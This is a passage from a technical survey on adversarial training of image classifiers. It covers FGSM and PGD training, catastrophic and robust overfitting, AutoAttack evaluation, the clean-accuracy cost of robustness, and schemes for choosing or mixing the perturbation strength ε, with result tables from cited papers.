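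Mądry and colleagues found the same weakness in their own networks. At large ε, networks trained with FGSM were not robust to PGD and had poor clean accuracy. FGSM training worked better at smaller ε because the loss was often close enough to linear within the ε-ball for FGSM and PGD to find similar perturbations.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training takes only about twice as much computation as standard training, so researchers kept trying to make it work. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter added a random start to FGSM training and reported 45% accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 after six minutes of training. They also identified a sudden failure, now called catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD collapses to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM can rise above clean accuracy. The collapse often happens within one epoch (a pass through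 the training set).

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested adversarially trained networks against attacks of different strengths. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an 18-layer ResNet variant. All five test strengths differ from the default training strength of ε = 8. N-FGSM is a one-step method that uses a larger random start and does not clip the perturbation to the ε-ball. TRADES is a multi-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

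| Training method | Test attack | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 9 | ε = 13 | ε = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 38.17% | 91.33% | 58.07% | 49.33% | 41.18% |
| FGSM | PGD | 0.19% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| FGSM with random start | PGD | 71.76% | 62.72% | 41.89% | 24.40% | 10.64% |
| N-FGSM | PGD | 69.08% | 61.35% | 44.31% | 27.94% | 14.21% |
| SORA | PGD | 68.97% | 62.72% | 43.97% | 28.45% | 14.17% |
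| PGD with ten steps | PGD | 70.50% | 63.10% | 45.94% | 30.32% | 16.96% |
| TRADES | PGD | 69.05% | 61.16% | 45.87% | 32.59% | 20.05% |

The FGSM-trained network labels 38% of images correctly under FGSM at ε = 3 but 91% at ε = 5. An attacker with a limit of 5 can make every change allowed under a limit of 3, so a competent attack should reduce accuracy at least as much. Teymourian and colleagues call this pattern epsilon overfitting. Along the FGSM direction, the loss rises to a peak near the original image, then falls again towards the distance at which the training examples lie. FGSM steps over this peak, but PGD finds it because it takes shorter steps.

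They also propose using the cosine similarity between the gradients before and after the attack step as a warning sign that takes almost no computation. The similarity is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In one FGSM training run, it began to fall around minibatch 3,775, about 50 minibatches before accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

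SORA, their training method, uses a related quantity to choose the step size. Let g be the gradient at the randomly shifted image, p its signs, and g′ the gradient after the step. The ratio p·g′/‖g‖₁ is 1 if the gradient has not changed, and it falls when entries shrink or change sign. SORA keeps a running average v of this ratio and sets the largest step for the next minibatch to

α* = min(α_max, α₀/(1 − v)),

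or simply to α_max if v is 1 or more. Each pixel then moves by a random amount between 0 and α*. With their settings, α₀ is about 5 and α_max is 16 at ε = 8. An average of 0.5 therefore limits the step to about 10, and an average above about 0.68 allows the full 16. The method clips only to the valid pixel range, so a training perturbation can reach 24 in a single pixel (8 from the random start and 16 from the step), three times the strength of the test attack at ε = 8.

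Teymourian and colleagues' tables don't fully support their claim that SORA matches or surpasses the best one-step methods on every dataset and network. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, SORA reaches 43.83% accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger test described below, while N-FGSM reaches 43.95% and ten-step PGD training 46.15%. PGD training also beats SORA at all five strengths in the table above. On a wider ResNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, N-FGSM reaches 16.58% and SORA 14.31%.

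SORA's advantage shows on PathMNIST, a set of small tissue images in nine classes, where many one-step methods collapse. With the 18-layer network, SORA has 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM. Two-step PGD training still does better, at 40.84%, but takes about one and a half times as much computation as SORA.

In the PathMNIST experiments, SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD depended far more on adapting the step size to the loss than on varying it randomly between pixels. Removing the adaptation lowered accuracy from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random variation lowered it only to 45.35%.

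A random start alone does not reliably fix the problem. Teymourian and colleagues trained an ordinary 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 by this method with three random seeds, and reported a mean AutoAttack accuracy of 14.15% with a standard deviation of 20.01 points. One run at about 42% and two at zero would produce these figures. The mean on a wider network was zero.

### How weak attacks misled evaluators

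Catastrophic overfitting is easy to miss when FGSM is the only test, as it often was in early papers. Mądry and colleagues cite a defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7 on the 0–1 scale. When ε is above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, which no classifier can label correctly except by luck. The reported accuracy was that high because FGSM failed to find such images.

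PGD can also fail if a defence masks the gradient. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 32 before the network receives it. Raising a pixel from 100 to 101 has no effect, because both values round to 96. The gradient at that pixel is zero, so its sign is zero and PGD never moves it. But raising a pixel from 108 to 116 changes the rounded value from 96 to 128, so an attacker with ε = 8 can change the network's input at that pixel by 32.

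In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine recent defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their adapted attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. If a defence includes a step such as rounding, for example, the attacker can run the network forward as usual but compute the gradient as if the rounding were absent. PGD training was among the defences that survived their examination.

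They also listed symptoms of masking. Without masking, an iterated attack should do more damage than a one-step attack, a white-box attack should do more than a transfer attack, and a larger ε should not make the attack less successful. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network passes the first two checks in the table above. The FGSM-trained network in Teymourian and colleagues' experiments fails the last one, with its jump from 38% to 91%. Passing these checks does not prove that a network is free of masking, since masking can be partial.

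Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to design and tune attacks for every network. It combines four:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss.
- The targeted version of Auto-PGD. A network can multiply all its scores by 1,000 without changing any label, and the cross-entropy gradient then often rounds to zero. The targeted version's loss divides one score difference by another, so the factor cancels out.
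- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label instead of the highest loss within a fixed ball.
- Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the network's scores, so masked gradients do not affect it.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts a network as robust on an image only if all four fail. Croce and Hein applied it to more than 50 published models. In all but one case, they found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) then used AutoAttack as the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard. RobustBench excludes networks with random outputs or mostly zero gradients, because AutoAttack is less reliable against them.

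Results from Teymourian and colleagues show that measured robustness can still depend heavily on the attack used. On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet trained with ten-step PGD keeps 51.89% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 47.17% under AutoAttack. The same architecture trained with NuAT, a one-step method that penalises differences between clean and attacked outputs, keeps 29.37% under PGD but 7.13% under AutoAttack, so an evaluator using only PGD would report about four times the robustness that AutoAttack finds.

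### Robust overfitting, more data and larger networks

Networks trained with multi-step PGD have a different weakness, called robust overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked robust accuracy throughout training. On test images it peaked soon after the first reduction in the learning rate and then declined, while on training images it kept rising. The network fits the training images too closely, whereas in catastrophic overfitting it fits one particular attack.

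Stopping training near the peak in robust test accuracy avoids most of the later drop. Rice and colleagues found that PGD training with early stopping matched the gains of almost all the more elaborate training methods published since 2017. Some apparent progress had therefore come from comparing new methods with baselines that had trained for too long. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss fall steadily during training, but they measured it on training images, so it could not have revealed this overfitting.

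More training data also makes models more robust, and the extra images can be synthetic. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set with images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8 without any external photographs.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues measured how robustness grows with network size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. Their best network reached about 74% accuracy on attacked images. The fitted curves level off near 90%, and the researchers estimate that people would also reach only about 90% on the attacked images. At ε = 8, some perturbations change a small CIFAR-10 picture so much that the original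 label no longer fits.

RobustBench's newest model dated from 2024 when Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled its results in mid-2026. The leaders on both main benchmarks came from *MeanSparse* by Amini and colleagues (2024):

| Benchmark | Leading network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | Wide ResNet with MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |

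Swin-L is a large transformer, a design that relates distant parts of an image to each other directly. MeanSparse modifies a network after adversarial training by replacing activations close to their mean with the mean itself. This added about one and a half points to the best earlier CIFAR-10 result. The operation passes no gradient near the mean, so these last gains need to be tested with attacks designed specifically against it. The much larger rise from 46% with ordinary PGD training to about 74% does not depend on MeanSparse.

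### The cost in clean accuracy

Robustness papers usually report a network's clean and robust accuracy, but not the clean accuracy the same network would have had with standard training. Bunzel calculated the difference in clean accuracy for 186 RobustBench models, using published accuracies of standard models as the reference. The difference between a robust model and the best standard model of any kind reflects their designs as well as the accuracy lost to robust training, so Bunzel also compared each model with a standard model of the same architecture, or of a related one if no figure was available.

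| Benchmark | Robust models | Mean gap to the best standard model | Mean gap to the same or a related architecture | Mean gap to the same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, ε = 8 | 98 | −12.0 points | −7.6 points | −7.9 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L2, radius 0.5 (0–1 scale) | 20 | −7.7 points | −3.5 points | −4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, ε = 8 | 38 | −29.5 points | −17.5 points | −14.0 points (10 models) |
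| ImageNet, L-infinity, ε = 4 | 30 | −17.9 points | −8.5 points | −8.5 points (30 models) |

The gap between the robust models and the best standard model overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, the best standard model is CoCa, at 91.0%. It was trained on billions of additional images, while 29 of the 30 robust models used no extra data. Bunzel also lists 91.0% as the best result without extra data, so the filter meant to exclude models like CoCa evidently failed.

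Comparing models by architecture is fairer but still inexact. For 94 of the 184 models with a match, the reference model has a related architecture rather than the same one. The accuracies also come from different papers and model collections, with different training recipes. On CIFAR-10, about a quarter of the robust models in the L-infinity group were trained on extra data, which may hide part of the drop in accuracy. The leaderboard also includes hybrids, such as one that combines a robust classifier with a standard one, so the averages do not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

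Experiments that hold the network and dataset fixed avoid most of these problems. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network on clean images by 7.9 points, from 95.2% to 87.3%. Ten-step PGD training lowered the accuracy of Teymourian and colleagues' 18-layer network by 13.6 points, from 92.94% to 79.37%, and by 20.3 points on CIFAR-100. Theory is needed to determine whether any training method could avoid such losses.

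### What robust accuracy measures

An attack can miss perturbations that a better one would find, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value for the test set. The 75.28% on CIFAR-10 means that a successful perturbation exists for at least 24.72% of the test images, counting those the network gets wrong without an attack. A better attack might also succeed on some of the other images.

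The bound also applies only to the stated threat, which here is changes of at most 8 per pixel. It covers random noise within that limit, because such noise can never do more damage than the worst perturbation allowed. But Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 25 changes about three quarters of the pixels by more than 8, and the attack test does not cover images that far from the originals.

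High robust accuracy also doesn't show what the representation encodes. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. Suppose the first layer of a network turns every pixel above 0.5 into 1 and every other pixel into 0. An attacker with ε = 0.3 can raise a pixel from 0.05 to 0.35, or lower one from 0.95 to 0.65, but the layer's output stays the same. The rest of the network could have the same features as a classifier trained on black-and-white digits without any attack, and the network would still have high robust accuracy.

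Something close to this happened on MNIST, where Schott and colleagues found that Mądry and colleagues' network performed little better than simple thresholding of the input. Thresholding would fail on CIFAR-10, where many pixels have intermediate values, because it would destroy much of the image. A network that resists attacks on CIFAR-10 must do something else, but its robust accuracy does not show whether it has learned the shapes of animals and vehicles or some other pattern that small perturbations cannot change.

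## Evidence from training at different and mixed strengths

Most of the robust networks described so far were trained at one strength, usually ε = 8 on CIFAR-10. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues drew ε at random instead, because networks trained at a fixed ε had become robust only at that strength. If this holds for PGD training too, a network trained at ε = 8 could still react strongly to changes of size 2, and its robust accuracy at 8 would be a poor measure of how sensitive its representation is in general.

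### Drawing ε at random

Kurakin and colleagues took each ε from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, rejected values beyond ±16 and dropped the sign. The result is a half-normal distribution cut off at two standard deviations. If φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative probability, its mean is

8 × (φ(0) − φ(2)) / (Φ(2) − ½) = 8 × 0.345 / 0.477 ≈ 5.8.

About 72% of draws fall below 8, from (Φ(1) − ½) / (Φ(2) − ½) = 0.341 / 0.477, and only about 9% exceed 12. Most training examples are therefore much weaker than the maximum of 16.

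Each minibatch of 32 was half unmodified images and half adversarial examples, and each adversarial example had 0.3 times the weight of an unmodified image in the loss. Adversarial examples therefore made up about 23% (4.8 / 20.8) of the total weight, which may help explain why clean accuracy fell so little.

The table shows the resulting accuracies on ImageNet under the one-step and iterated least-likely-class attacks described earlier.

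| Training | Test attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One-step | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Random ε | One-step | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Standard | Iterated | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Random ε | Iterated | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

The network trained with random ε does about equally well at all four strengths under the one-step attack, but not under the iterated attack. Kurakin and colleagues give no figures for a network trained at a fixed ε, so the table cannot show that randomly sampling ε caused the even one-step results.

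In *MAT*, Song, Cheng and colleagues (2017) compared training at one strength with training at several. They trained copies of a six-layer MNIST network on equal numbers of clean and FGSM images, with ε at 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15 on the 0–1 scale. Each copy did best against attacks near its own training strength, so the accuracy curves crossed.

They then combined several strengths in two ways. Mixed MAT trains one network on the clean images plus a set of adversarial examples for each strength. Parallel MAT trains a separate copy of the network for each strength and combines their outputs by a weighted vote. The table gives accuracy averaged over a range of test strengths. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

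| Dataset | Standard training | Single strength | Mixed MAT | Parallel MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 82.13% | 96.50% | 95.76% | 97.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.73% | 65.86% | 65.81% | 75.35% |
| SVHN | 44.04% | 90.21% | 91.31% | 91.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.77% | 45.27% | 57.12% | 61.94% |

Mixing strengths within one network made little difference on three of the datasets. It improved results by about 12 points on CIFAR-100, but extra data may explain some of that gain. When Song and colleagues kept the training set at its original size and divided it among the strengths, mixing sometimes lowered accuracy. Parallel MAT did better than mixed MAT throughout, but on CIFAR-10 it was about four times as large, and a version reduced to a comparable size no longer did better.

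Song and colleagues also used a weak attack. They made both the training and the test examples with FGSM on another network, so the trained network could learn to recognise the traces of this one method. On CIFAR-100, both versions of MAT have a higher average accuracy under attack than the other network's 54.3% on clean images, which may be a sign of label leaking.

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used the half-normal sampling with an iterated attack to train baseline networks for comparison with its own defence, which shifts an image towards more probable pixel values before classifying it. A 62-layer ResNet adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with the basic iterative method was 87% accurate on clean images. Under the most damaging of the paper's attacks, its accuracy was 74% at ε = 2, 32% at ε = 8 and 6% at ε = 16.

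The same ResNet trained with FGSM, also at random strengths, kept 88%, 91% and 91% accuracy under FGSM but only 24%, 7% and 0% under the iterated attack. Varying ε therefore did not make up for a weak training attack. None of these experiments trained a network at a fixed ε, so they don't show whether varying ε improved training with the iterated attack.

### Why a large ball covers smaller ones

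For a given network and image, let M(ε) be the highest loss in the L-infinity ball of radius ε. A perturbation that changes no pixel by more than 2 also changes no pixel by more than 8. The smaller ball therefore lies inside the larger one, and

M(2) ≤ M(8).

The same reasoning applies to errors. If no perturbation of up to 8 changes the predicted label, no perturbation of up to 2 does either. A network's true robust accuracy at a smaller ε is therefore at least as high as at its training ε. If PGD comes close to the inner maximum, a network that has become robust at 8 must also be robust at 2.

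Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained networks fit this argument, since they did at least as well against attacks weaker than those used in training. This result contradicts the earlier observation that networks become robust only at the strength used in training.

The one-step attacks may explain the conflict. FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε unless the pixel is near black or white. With ε fixed at 16, the training set contains clean images and images at distance 16 but nothing in between, so the loss can stay high at distance 4 without affecting the training loss. The FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network that did far worse at ε = 3 than at ε = 5 shows this pattern. Drawing ε at random adds examples at intermediate distances, but only in the one direction computed from a single gradient. PGD takes shorter steps, so it can find a loss peak close to the original image.

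*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a result similar to the 2016 observation in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. It compares agents trained under attacks of constant size with agents trained under attacks whose size is drawn uniformly at random from zero to a maximum. Agents trained at a constant size did well at that size, but their robustness carried over poorly to much smaller or larger attacks. Training with random sizes gave robustness over a wider range. A third method, which adapts the size of the attack to preserve some of the reward, gave the best balance between robustness and ordinary performance.

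This result does not refute the argument from nested balls, because that argument requires an attack that finds the worst perturbation. The attack in these experiments is called FGM, usually short for the fast gradient method, a one-step relative of FGSM. The result also may not carry over to image classifiers, because an agent's actions affect which situations it faces next.

*How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) reports an apparent exception for networks trained with L2 attacks. It measures how rare harmful perturbations are at a given distance from the image. They generally became more common as the distance grew, but they were especially rare at the training radius of 0.5 and slightly more common just inside it. One interpretation is that training had removed adversarial examples at that radius but not inside it. However, the measure counts only perturbations of exactly the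 stated length, so its value at 0.5 leaves out the shorter harmful perturbations that an attacker with a limit of 0.5 can also use.

### Training at every strength from 0 to 12

The argument compares attack strengths for one network, so it does not imply that a network trained at ε = 8 is as accurate at ε = 2 as one trained at ε = 2. The difference is clearest on clean images, which correspond to ε = 0. A PGD-trained network classifies clean images at least as accurately as attacked ones, but often less accurately than a network with standard training does.

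Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, made the comparison between networks. They used PGD to train 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 at every whole-number ε from 1 to 12, trained another on clean images, and tested them all with 20-step PGD. These are the accuracies for the even training strengths:

| Training ε | Clean | Attack at 2 | Attack at 4 | Attack at 6 | Attack at 8 | Attack at 10 | Attack at 12 |
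|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.79% | 77.85% | 56.39% | 35.31% | 19.37% | 9.63% | 4.28% |
| 4 | 88.09% | 79.08% | 65.46% | 50.31% | 36.20% | 24.41% | 15.48% |
| 6 | 86.35% | 77.77% | 67.82% | 55.59% | 44.29% | 33.58% | 24.16% |
| 8 | 84.63% | 76.69% | 68.50% | 58.60% | 48.77% | 39.64% | 31.17% |
| 10 | 83.32% | 74.13% | 66.88% | 59.12% | 51.08% | 43.21% | 35.74% |
| 12 | 83.50% | 71.01% | 65.20% | 58.97% | 52.53% | 45.67% | 39.27% |

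Accuracy falls steadily from left to right in every row, as expected from the argument. Each column shows how accuracy against a given attack depends on training strength. Against an attack at 2, the network trained at 12 is about eight points less accurate than the one trained at 4.

The best training strength is usually higher than the attack strength. Training at 4 works best against attacks at 2, with a gain of 1.2 points over training at 2. Training at 8 works best against attacks at 4, with a gain of 3.0 points over training at 4. Sridhar and colleagues recommend "overdesigning", which means raising the training ε above the expected attack strength until the validation error starts to rise.

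The best training ε here is about twice the attack strength, though their abstract describes it as slightly larger. The network trained at 12 does best against attacks at 8 and above, but 12 is the highest strength they tried, so the best strength may be higher. For attacks at 6, the best training strength is 11 in their main text, 9 in their appendix and 10 in their table of accuracies. These three networks are within half a percentage point of accuracy, which is about the size of the sampling error on 10,000 test images.

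A wider ResNet showed the same pattern with smaller gains. Against attacks of strength 8, its accuracy was 55.81% after training at strength 10, compared with 53.72% after training at 8 and 54.67% after training at 12.

One possible explanation is that robustness carries over imperfectly from training images to test images. A network that barely resists changes of up to 8 around its training images will resist only smaller changes around new ones, and training with larger changes leaves some margin for this. The gains were measured only using PGD with cross-entropy loss, so they might be smaller under AutoAttack.

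In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal and colleagues found a smaller effect when they raised the CIFAR-10 training ε by 10% and 20%, to 8.8 and 9.6, and tested at 8. The networks reached robust accuracies of 51.65% and 51.81%, or 58.72% and 58.77% with additional unlabelled images. The researchers conclude that tuning the training radius can improve robustness marginally. These results do not cover training at twice the strength of the attack.

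### What mixing can still offer under PGD

If PGD finds the maximum loss, M(ε), training at a large ε also covers smaller strengths. Training with a randomly drawn ε minimises the average of M(ε) over the draws. Since M never decreases as ε grows, its average over draws between 0 and 16 cannot exceed M(16), so random sampling is a milder requirement than training at 16. Compared with training at a fixed ε of 8, it is milder in 72% of draws and stricter in the other 28%.

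Under PGD, the case for mixing training strengths has to depend on three other considerations: clean accuracy, images that no classifier can classify robustly at a large ε, and attacks stronger than those used in training.

Clean accuracy usually falls as the training ε rises, but how much it falls depends heavily on the training method. In the table above, it drops by about five points between ε = 2 and ε = 12. Teymourian and colleagues trained networks with N-FGSM, the one-step method with a larger random start, and clean accuracy fell from 87.40% at ε = 4 to 79.05% at 8, 69.36% at 12 and 61.20% at 16.

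Sridhar and colleagues' standard network has a clean accuracy of only 85.58%, while Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, report 94.21% for an 18-layer ResNet with standard training. The small differences in clean accuracy across Sridhar and colleagues' networks therefore do not mean that adversarial training barely reduces clean accuracy.

Balaji and colleagues argue for mixing training strengths because a uniform ε is too large for some images and too small for others. They show a CIFAR-10 picture of a bird whose ball of radius 8 contains images that look like deer. A network that labels the whole ball "bird" must misclassify those images. Other images are so far from any other class that the network could resist changes much larger than 8 without losing clean accuracy.

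The deer-like images inside the ball are not in the training set. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that CIFAR-10 images with different labels are at least about 54 apart in L-infinity distance, far more than the 16 at which two balls of radius 8 would touch. A classifier could in principle label every CIFAR-10 image correctly throughout its ball. Infeasibility at ε = 8 therefore depends on images that people could encounter but that the dataset lacks. The human study in the previous section supports this to some extent, since it estimated that people would label only about 90% of attacked images correctly at this strength.

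The problem is clearer at larger strengths. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras and colleagues allowed changes of 0.125 on the 0–1 scale, or about 32 on the 0–255 scale, to alter CIFAR-10 images visibly. They note that changes this large can alter an image's true class, which makes training against them impossible.

The last reason is the loss of robustness beyond the training strength. Mądry and colleagues saw a sharp drop on MNIST just above ε = 0.3. The CIFAR-10 table shows no similar drop just above the training strength. The network trained at 8 loses 9.8 points when the attack rises from 6 to 8, and 9.1 points when it rises from 8 to 10. The drop on MNIST may come from the pixel thresholding described earlier, which cancels changes only up to a certain size.

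The same table gives a rough idea of how much mixing could gain on CIFAR-10. Suppose the attacker uses each of the six strengths equally often. The network trained at 12 then averages 55.4% accuracy. A defender who knew each attack's strength in advance and always chose the best of the six networks would average 57.4%. Mixed training might produce a network better than any of these six, so the two-point difference is not a strict limit. But the comparison suggests that mixing would mainly improve accuracy on clean and weakly attacked images, where training at 12 reduces accuracy most.

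### How the main schemes choose ε

The schemes below set ε at random or according to the stage of training or the image. Except where noted, they leave the rest of the training loop unchanged.

```
Random ε, for each image:
    repeat: z ← normal draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 8
    until |z| ≤ 16
    ε ← |z|

Growing ε, in epoch t of a warm-up lasting T epochs:
    ε ← ε_max · min(1, t/T)

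Raising ε until the model errs, for each image:
    ε ← ε_min
    repeat:
        take a few PGD steps in the ball of radius ε
        stop if the model errs or the step limit is reached
        ε ← min(c · ε, ε_max)
    train on the last image found

Instance adaptive ε, for image i with stored value εᵢ:
    if the model resists PGD at εᵢ + γ:  new ← εᵢ + γ
    else if it resists PGD at εᵢ:        new ← εᵢ
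    else:                                new ← εᵢ − γ
    εᵢ ← (1 − β) · εᵢ + β · new
    train on a PGD example at εᵢ
```

The *PixelDefend* baseline is the main evidence on random ε under iterated training. It has higher clean accuracy than Sridhar and colleagues' network trained at a fixed ε of 8 (87% against 84.63%), but much lower robust accuracy at ε = 8 (32% against 48.77%). Both differences are in the direction expected from training at a mean ε of 5.8. However, the network designs, training settings and attacks also differ, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of the effect of sampling ε.

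Increasing ε during training gives the network time to learn useful features before it is trained on strong attacks. This could especially help small networks, since PGD training sometimes makes them predict the same class for every image. In the closest comparison, ε stays fixed during training and only the strength of the attack changes. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) starts with weak attacks and strengthens them later, and reports substantially higher robustness than standard PGD training on CIFAR-10. The benefit shrank as ε was reduced from 8 to 2 across experiments. At smaller ε, the inner maximum is easier to find from the start. The test attack was ten-step PGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

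Starting adversarial training too late can also reduce robustness. Kurakin and colleagues trained on clean images alone for up to the first 40,000 of about 150,000 updates. Final clean accuracy hardly changed, but longer delays lowered accuracy on large perturbations by up to 4%.

In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019), Wong and colleagues raised ε until the model made a mistake. They wanted to avoid a "robustness cliff", where accuracy drops sharply under an attack slightly stronger than the one used in training. Their perturbations move brightness between neighbouring pixels, and ε limits the total amount moved, weighted by distance. An ε of 0.5 allows half of the image's brightness to move by one pixel. For MNIST, ε started at 0.1 and grew by a factor of 1.4 every five steps, for at most 50 steps, so it could reach about 2.1 (0.1 × 1.4⁹). For CIFAR-10,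 it grew from 0.01 to at most 0.38.

Because the attack stops at the first error, images close to the decision boundary change only slightly, so training rarely includes images that have truly become another class. On CIFAR-10, the scheme raised accuracy from 3% to 76% against a longer version of the training attack, with up to 400 steps and a strength of 0.1, while clean accuracy fell from 94.70% to 80.69%. Wong and colleagues did not train a network at a fixed ε for comparison, so the gain shows that adversarial training works for these perturbations, but not that raising ε gradually helps.

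Balaji and colleagues properly compared instance adaptive training with training at fixed strengths. The method stores an ε for each training image and adjusts it each time the image is used. For example, if the stored value is 8, with γ = 2 and β = 0.1, and the network resists PGD at 10, the value becomes 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2. It stays at 8 if the network resists at 8 but not at 10, and falls to 7.8 if the network fails at both. Testing these strengths takes one or two additional PGD runs per image.

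For roughly the first ten epochs, every image gets the same ε, because a new network fails on almost every image and the stored values would otherwise shrink quickly. If the network misclassifies an image even without an attack, it trains on the unmodified version.

The table compares this method with PGD training at a fixed ε of 8. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack with two restarts, also at an ε of 8.

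| Dataset and network | Fixed ε: clean | Fixed ε: robust | Adaptive ε: clean | Adaptive ε: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer ResNet | 83.20% | 42.36% | 87.26% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 86.85% | 44.84% | 91.34% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, 18-layer ResNet | 55.11% | 19.91% | 63.90% | 17.11% |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 59.58% | 25.49% | 68.80% | 24.36% |

Clean accuracy rises by four to nine points, while robust accuracy falls by one to three points in three cases and rises in the fourth. A lower fixed ε would also raise clean accuracy and lower robustness, so Balaji and colleagues trained networks at every fixed strength from 1 to 8. The adaptive networks lay above the resulting trade-off curve, which is the best evidence here that varying ε between images does more than lower its average.

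The advantage may still depend on how well the fixed-strength networks were trained. Sridhar and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet at a fixed ε of 5 that had 87.95% clean accuracy and 41.00% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at an ε of 8. That is close to the adaptive result for a network of the same depth, although Balaji and colleagues' longer attack would probably lower the 41.00% a little.

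The published comparison used a thorough PGD attack of a thousand steps, but it did not include a different kind of attack such as AutoAttack, which appeared later. The wide CIFAR-10 network's white-box accuracy rose, but its accuracy against perturbations generated from an independently trained copy fell from 62.77% to 58.20%.

On ImageNet, the fixed-strength network was trained at ε = 16. With a 50-layer ResNet, the adaptive method gave higher accuracy than fixed-strength training on clean images (62.71% versus 50.99%) and at ε = 8 (54.63% versus 49.11%), but lower accuracy at ε = 16 (22.72% versus 35.82%). The attacks in these tests tried to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier to resist than an attack that accepts any error. There was no fixed-strength network trained at a lower ε, such as 8, so we cannot tell whether adapting ε to each image worked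 better than lowering it for all of them.

Other schemes use different rules to set ε for each image. Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, by Ding and colleagues (2018), searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the network err, up to a maximum distance, and trains on the image with that perturbation. The MMA paper reported 47.18% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, but Croce and Hein measured 41.44% with AutoAttack, a larger gap than most in the table above. Customized adversarial training (CAT), by Cheng and colleagues (2020), increases an image's ε in small steps while the network still labels the attacked version correctly, and makes the training label less certain as ε grows. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024) use vulnerability-aware budgets, which depend on how confidently the network classifies the clean image. Sridhar and colleagues point out that such schemes usually have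 an upper limit on ε, so the trainer still has to choose a strength.

### Mixed norms

Mixing strengths differs from mixing norms because balls of different radii in the same norm are nested, while an L-infinity ball and an L2 ball often are not. For three pixels, an L-infinity limit of 8 allows the change (8, 8, 8), whose L2 length is 13.9, but rules out (10, 0, 0). An L2 limit of 10 allows the second change but not the first. Training against one norm therefore need not protect against the other, even if the attack finds the exact maximum. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proposed training on the most damaging of several attacks, or on all of them together. At each iteration of PGD, Maini and colleagues compute a step for each norm and keep the one that raises the loss most. Researchers measure the result by union accuracy, the share of images that a network labels correctly under every attack.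 *RAMP* (2024) reports higher union accuracy than an earlier method, E-AT, when training from scratch with L-infinity limits of 2, 4, 12 and 16.

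## Theory of which features survive adversarial training

The choice of ε affects both how large an attack a classifier can resist and which features it can use. In several simplified models, one can calculate which features adversarial training keeps and how much it reduces clean accuracy.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The claim that adversarial training makes representations rely on discriminative features needs a definition of "discriminative". Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give one for problems with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, with mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

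E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ.

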